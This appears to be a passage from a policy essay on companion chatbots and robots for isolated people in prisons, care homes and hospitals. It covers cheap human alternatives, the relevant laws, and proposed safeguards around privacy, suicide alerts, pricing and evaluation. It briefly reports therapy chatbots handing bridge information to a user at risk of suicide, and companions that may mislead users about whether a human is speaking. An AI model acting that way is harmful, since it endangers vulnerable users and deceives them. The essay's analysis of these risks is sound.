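People in institutions are often alone because of a decision someone made. A man in solitary confinement has nobody to talk to because the prison has locked him up alone, and a care home resident has nobody to sit with at teatime because the home has budgeted for two care workers instead of three. A machine that makes this isolation more bearable may also make it easier to leave unchanged, since fewer people will complain. Jecker's supporters can fairly answer that a better budget in five years will not help a resident who is lonely this afternoon. But that justifies a robot only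 if no affordable human contact is available sooner.

### Human company at low cost

In a Texas trial, callers with very little training reduced loneliness by telephone. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 240 adults recruited through a meal delivery charity in the summer of 2020. More than half lived alone, and most were at least 65. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received calls for four weeks from one of 16 people aged 17 to 23, who had learned some basic techniques of empathetic conversation. The callers rang daily for the first five days, and then each participant could choose fewer calls, down to two a week.

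Loneliness fell by 1.1 points more in the group that received calls than in the control group (interval 0.5 to 1.7), on the same 3-to-9 scale that Chen and colleagues used in Guangzhou. Depression and anxiety also improved. The difference in loneliness is about as large as the one between chatbot users and non-users in Guangzhou, but this study assigned the calls at random, so it is much better evidence that the calls helped.

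The calls in the Texas trial had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.3 for the robot in Tokyo. The comparison is rough because the Texas trial took place during the pandemic, when a call may have meant more than usual. Thirteen people dropped out of the group with calls and only one from the control group, which could have inflated the effect. As in Tokyo, participants knew which group they were in. Even so, each caller looked after only seven or eight people, and a charity could organise similar calls for many homebound people without buying robots.

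Prisons are harder for volunteers to reach, but text messages can connect them with prisoners in their cells. Since April 2023, prisoners at HMP Thameside, a privately run prison in London, have been able to use a device in their cells to text Shout, a free, confidential crisis service that is staffed by trained volunteers and open all night. In its first months the service had 800 conversations with prisoners, according to Mental Health Innovations, the charity that runs it. About 15% concerned isolation and loneliness, and another 15% suicidal thoughts. The charity says that 71% of users found their conversation helpful. These are the charity's own figures, without a control group or a loneliness score, so they do not show how much the service helped. Still, a prison with the equipment for a chatbot could use it to connect prisoners to people.

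Free phone calls are simpler still, because they involve people the prisoner already knows. Bridge Michigan reports that by 2025 at least six American states, most recently New York, had moved to make prison calls free. Michigan still charged 8.7 cents a minute, so a 20-minute call every day would cost about $52 a month. Where price is all that keeps families from talking, cheaper calls would restore human contact.

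These alternatives weaken the claim that isolated people would otherwise have nobody, but it still holds for some people some of the time. Free calls don't help a prisoner whose family has died or cut him off. A Shout volunteer will help him through a crisis, but is unlikely to be the same person next time or to spend two hours discussing baseball. A resident with dementia may be unable to use a phone, and may want company many times a day, at hours when even a well-staffed home has nobody free.

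## Safeguards for closed settings

Existing rules cover prisons or companion chatbots, but rarely both. European guidance on AI in prisons does not mention companion chatbots, and the first American laws on companion chatbots have no special provisions for people who are locked in or too ill to leave. An institution that wants to use companion chatbots responsibly has to add its own safeguards.

### Adler's two tests

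Julian Adler's October 2026 brief for the Center for Justice Innovation, *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, suggests standards for chatbots in the American justice system. Adler judges a chatbot by whether the person using it "can question what it tells them, and knows who else is listening", and sets aside whether a machine can understand someone as well as a person can. The brief's advice to agencies, companies and clinicians is not binding.

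A prisoner needs another source of information to question a chatbot properly. A man phoning Nova from a Missouri prison, for example, needs a law library, a caseworker or a friend who will look things up. He also needs to know who is listening, including who may search the recording years later.

A prison could apply both tests by asking the people who use the chatbot, but a chatbot that helps nobody could still pass. A resident with advanced dementia would fail both tests however carefully the care home explained things, so a relative or member of staff would have to question the chatbot on the resident's behalf.

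### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) is official guidance on AI in prisons and probation for the organisation's 46 member states. Its definition of AI covers chatbots. Under the recommendation, prisons should use AI only where strictly necessary, and to assist staff, not replace them. Tools for rehabilitation "should not replace regular face-to-face human contact between professionals and the offenders". Prisons should also use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for.

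The recommendation does not bind governments, and its wording is open to interpretation. It does not define "regular" contact. Another paragraph allows AI to manage prisoners' appointments if it does not "impede or replace entirely" their meetings with family and professionals. A governor who halved visits could argue that he had not replaced them entirely, though he would find it harder to deny impeding them.

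### The European Union's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its ban on exploiting vulnerable people is narrow. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies only if a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation, has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

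The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on it (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025). The guidelines' examples include scams aimed at older people and unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive use, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. An AI companion might break the ban if it used such rewards to make a lonely prisoner spend his wages, but probably not if he simply talked to it more than was good for him.

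DLA Piper also lists a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice, leading to scams and significant harm. Livana, the AI grandson in the French care home, plays a relative too, but the home uses it to calm residents. This use is probably lawful unless it seriously harms someone.

### Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. ElliQ and Meela probably do, but a careers chatbot without memory, such as ViaChat, would not.

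The operator must take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. At the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, the operator must also tell the user that they are not talking to a human. The notice at the start is required only once a day. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The definition of an operator covers people and businesses, so it may leave out a state agency that hands out the machines, but not the company that runs them.

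California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It requires crisis referrals, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. However, the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice to adults only if "a reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human. A resident with dementia may make that mistake when most people would not.

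The scope of California's law is also uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that people may disagree about whether repeated interactions amount to a "sustained" relationship. Talking to Nova for ten minutes a month might not count as one.

A second California law goes further for minors by limiting how long they can talk to chatbots and requiring operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Neither New York's law nor SB 243 requires an operator to alert anyone about an adult.

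Illinois and Nevada have banned the use of AI to treat mental health, according to Fortune (2025). The bans could stop prisons there from offering an AI therapist, though perhaps not from offering similar software as a companion.

| Rule | Status | Prison | Care home | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler's brief | Advice | Yes, in the United States | No | No |
| Council of Europe recommendation | Non-binding | Yes, in member states | No | Only for prisoners' care |
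| EU AI Act ban | Binding | Yes, though imprisonment alone may not count as a "social situation" | Yes | Yes, for patients who are vulnerable through age or disability |
| New York law | Binding | Probably, through the supplier | Yes, if the product fits the definition | Yes, if the product fits the definition |
| California's SB 243 | Binding | Probably, through the supplier | Yes, if the product fits the definition | Yes, if the product fits the definition |
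| California's 2026 law | Signed September 2026 | Only for minors | Rarely relevant | Only for minors |

### A floor under human contact

A care home could make its promise not to replace staff with robots measurable by setting a minimum for human conversation. Before the robots arrive, an observer would record how long staff and visitors spend talking to residents, excluding remarks made while washing or feeding them. The home would then agree not to let the average fall below its starting level.

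Checking whether a facility meets the floor requires repeating the observation. Two eight-hour visits every three months would take 64 hours a year and cost about $1,000 at the median wage for American care workers. The visits should be unannounced, because staff may chat more when they know they are being observed. A prison could get much of the same information from its door records and visitor logs.

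A minimum for human contact based on what a person already has would be useless for a man in solitary confinement, who has almost none. His minimum would have to come from an outside standard. For example, it could be set at more than two hours of meaningful contact a day, which would take him outside the Mandela Rules' definition of solitary confinement.

Managers will object that they cannot guarantee staff time during a flu outbreak or when nobody applies for a job. Averaging staff time over three months would help with an outbreak. Recruitment is a harder problem, because a home that was going to lose staff anyway could fall below the minimum without the robots having replaced anyone. The penalty for falling below it should be financial, such as repaying part of a subsidy, because taking the robots away would leave residents with even less company.

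Human contact may also make chatbots and apps more useful. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) summarises a British expert meeting, whose participants saw good evidence for some of these tools, including ones that help with addiction. The tools added value when they supported people's relationships with probation staff instead of replacing them. People on probation live in the community, so the finding may not apply to people in prison.

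### Refusing without penalty

Someone who declines an AI companion should keep everything else, including visits, privileges and staff attention. American research rules already require an assurance that parole boards will ignore a prisoner's participation in a study, and a prison could give the same assurance about chatbot use outside research. It could also withhold the list of users from the officers who assign jobs and cells.

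An inspector could check whether people are free to refuse the AI by comparing how staff treat users and refusers, and by counting refusals. In the Pepper trial, fewer than half of the 99 residents who passed screening agreed to take part, so a home where every resident has accepted a robot may not have asked them properly.

The main burden is providing an alternative, such as calls from a volunteer, for people who refuse. Operators of check-in services like CareCall have a stronger objection, because a person who stops answering may have collapsed. They could separate the safety check from the conversation by letting anyone who doesn't want to chat press a button each morning to show that they are up. Staff would contact them only if they didn't press it.

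### Keeping support apart from surveillance

Prisoners cannot safely confide in a chatbot if investigators can read what they tell it. The American privacy organisation EPIC (2022) recommended to the US Department of Justice that justice-system chatbots collect only the data they need, keep it only as long as they need it and use it only for the service's stated purpose. It argued that people on parole or probation cannot meaningfully consent to wider uses, even when the chatbot clearly discloses them.

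EPIC cites Crisis Text Line, a non-profit American suicide hotline, as a warning. The hotline licensed a company building a customer service product to use data from people seeking help. People who feared that their messages would be used this way might not have texted at all.

Security staff have less reason to monitor a closed chatbot than phone calls, because a prisoner can threaten a witness by phone but cannot reach one through the chatbot. They will still object that they cannot see what prisoners ask a private chatbot, and a prisoner could ask it to help plan an escape. The supplier can train the chatbot to refuse such requests without giving officers the transcripts.

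An auditor could test whether chatbot conversations are kept separate from the security department by opening an account for a fictitious prisoner and telling the chatbot about a hidden phone. If the prisoner's name later appears in the department's records, the separation has failed.

To keep conversations private, the prison would have to pay for storage outside its call-screening system, and its supplier would have to give up the right to train other products on them. Even then, a court might order the supplier to hand over whatever it has kept. Deleting conversations soon after they end reduces that risk, but the chatbot then can't follow up on them, for example by asking how a parole hearing went. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short summary that the prisoner can read and delete.

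### Reminders for people who forget

New York's reminders are too infrequent for many people with dementia. A resident who talked to Meela for ten minutes at 9 a.m. and again at 4 p.m. might hear only one. A home could ask the supplier to add a short reminder at the start of every conversation, which should cost very little.

Staff could check whether the reminders work by asking a few residents, soon after a conversation, who they were talking to. If many say it was a person, the reminders are failing.

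Suppliers may object that frequent reminders spoil the conversation, and for some residents they will. If a reminder upsets a resident or she forgets it within a minute, repeating it more often will not help. The home should instead switch to a companion she is less likely to mistake for someone she knows.

Robots that switch between software and a remote operator need a different notice. If the robot Robin told a child on a ward that no human was talking, the statement would be false whenever an operator took over. A coloured light could show when a person is speaking.

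### A prisoner who wants to die

Suppose a man alone in his cell tells the chatbot on his tablet that he wants to die. The prison has a duty to protect his life, and in the United States, officials who know about a serious risk of suicide and disregard it can be liable. But the man may have spoken only because he thought no officer would hear. If the prison responds by moving him to a bare cell under observation, he may keep quiet next time, and so may everyone on the wing who hears about it.

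The simplest design gives a user in danger the number of a crisis line, which is all that New York's law requires. This keeps the conversation private, but the user may be unable to call at the time, and nobody in the building knows about the danger. Even people who are free to seek help often don't. In a June 2026 paper, Adler cites a poll in which 58% of people who had asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a human provider.

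The opposite design sends a prisoner's whole conversation to the control room. Someone can reach him within minutes, but officers can also read what he said about his cellmate or his court case.

A third possibility is to connect him by text to a trained volunteer outside, like those who answer prisoners at HMP Thameside. The volunteer could find out whether he means to act tonight and alert the prison only if he does, so most conversations would stay private. But the volunteer cannot see him or open the door, and he may stop replying.

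A combination of these designs would probably work best:

1. Before he first uses the chatbot, the prison tells him that it will alert staff if his life seems to be in danger, and that it will not pass on anything else he says.
2. When he says that he wants to die, the chatbot asks whether he intends to act tonight.
3. If he says yes, stops answering or gives an unclear reply, the software alerts the nurse on duty, whose name is on the rota. The alert contains his cell number and the risk, but no transcript.
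4. The nearest officer checks on him immediately. The nurse arrives within ten minutes and talks to him before anyone decides to move him.
5. If he says no, the chatbot connects him to a volunteer and offers a visit from the nurse in the morning.
6. If the nurse does not acknowledge an alert within two minutes, it goes to the officer in charge.

This breaks his confidence only as far as necessary to protect his life, and he knows about the exception beforehand. Some men will still say nothing because of the exception. That loss seems acceptable, since a prison that promised complete secrecy would have to leave a man alone after he said he was about to kill himself.

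The response to an alert matters as much as how well the software detects danger. Suppose 1,000 prisoners use the chatbot and five of them are in danger in a given week. If the software catches 80% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will find four of the five and raise about ten false alarms. A nurse could talk to all 14 prisoners for 15 minutes each in three and a half hours, whereas moving them all to bare cells would isolate ten who were not in danger.

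The software would also miss one man in danger. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Therapy bots* describes a Stanford test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. Two popular therapy chatbots simply gave the information. A prisoner might be just as indirect, for example by asking how to leave his belongings to a friend.

CareCall's developers refused to link the system to the emergency services because it might miss emergencies. That risk is a good reason to keep the cell's emergency bell and the officers' usual rounds, but not a good reason to ignore the emergencies that the software does detect.

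An inspector could test the route by sending a message from a test account at night, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the nurse takes to arrive. Keeping one nurse on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, so a small prison could train officers for the role instead. Some managers might prefer a system that never sends alerts, for fear that a bereaved family's lawyer would use an unanswered one against them. The contract should therefore make alerts compulsory.

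On a hospital ward, nurses are already awake and nearby, so the same route would take much less effort. A children's ward in California should alert a nurse as well as the parents, who may be asleep at home.

### Free or capped prices

Prices can exclude the people with the least company. An hour's phone call to Nova costs $3 in Missouri. One participant in Eiger and colleagues' study reported a wage of 21 cents an hour, at which the call would take more than 14 hours' work to pay for. An inspector could make the same comparison in any prison by dividing the price of an hour's conversation by the prison's hourly wage.

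A prison could make the chatbot free for prisoners by paying the supplier a flat fee. New York paid roughly $780 a year for each ElliQ, and software on tablets that prisoners already have would probably cost less. A company that charges by the minute earns more when a lonely man cannot stop talking, and a flat fee removes the incentive to prolong conversations. Suppliers may object that every minute of conversation uses computing time. Because a flat fee also creates a weaker incentive to provide as little as possible, the contract should specify a minimum number of hours. The supplier should never cut off a conversation about suicide because the user's allowance has run out.

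Making only the chatbot free could draw prisoners away from their families. A man with little money has a reason to choose a free chatbot over a call to his mother that costs 8.7 cents a minute, as calls did in Michigan. Any price cap should cover family calls too. The prison would lose its commission on them, which is likely to be the real objection in jails that depend on the money.

### Independent evaluation before expansion

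New York spent years expanding and renewing its ElliQ programme without a controlled trial. The Council of Europe recommends regular evaluation by independent experts, with the cost of evaluation factored into a project's initial funding. Mathematica's *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* suggests that American states could require ethics reviews, pilots or randomised trials of chatbots for behavioural health.

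A useful trial has to be fairly large. Detecting a three-point difference on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale, about the size of the effect in Tokyo, takes roughly 175 people in each group. This assumes a standard deviation of 10 and a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. New York had more than enough robots for such a trial. A care home with 60 residents is too small, so homes would have to pool their results. The evaluators should also measure human contact, publish their plan beforehand and take their fee from the public funder, not the supplier.

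Operators who have too few machines for everyone can run a trial by delivering them in random order. This does not lengthen the average wait, so it answers the possible objection that lonely people cannot wait for a trial. Operators may also object that the software will have changed by the time the results appear. Evaluators cannot test every update, but a new trial is worth the expense after a major change, such as the addition of a language model.

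*Carefully and humanely progressing responsible and ethical digitisation in probation* (Knight, 2025) recommends regular surveys and focus groups, and designing digital tools with their users. These are cheap ways to find faults such as a voice that is too quiet. But surveys cannot replace a comparison group, especially among prisoners who are grateful for any service.

EPIC warns that audits without consequences can become a formality. A contract could avoid this by allowing a pilot in one prison and requiring an acceptable result before the supplier can expand to others.

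### When a supplier closes or a contract ends

Missouri prisoners' fear of losing their files is a reason to plan for the end of a contract before signing it. The Council of Europe's recommendation applies its general principles to decommissioning AI, but sets no notice period and gives users no right to their data.

A contract could require 90 days' notice and a copy of each user's messages and photographs in a format that other devices can open. Before signing, the buyer should test this by asking the supplier to export one volunteer's files and opening them on another company's device. The supplier could also place three months' running costs with a third party in case it goes bankrupt. For a programme the size of New York's, that would be about $175,000.

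Small companies will object that they cannot afford to set aside so much money. The buyer could pay instead, since a state can bear the risk more easily than a start-up or an isolated widow. Suppliers may also refuse to hand over their software because it is a trade secret, but users don't need the software to keep their own photographs and messages.

Returning data to prisoners can compromise their privacy, because officers may search a cell and read a printout. Prisoners should be able to choose whether to keep a copy, send one to someone outside or have the supplier delete the data.

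Some users will miss the companion itself. Care home staff could introduce a replacement while the old robot is still there, and keep the same name and daily routine. They should also plan extra visits for the weeks after a robot leaves, especially for residents who talked to it every day.
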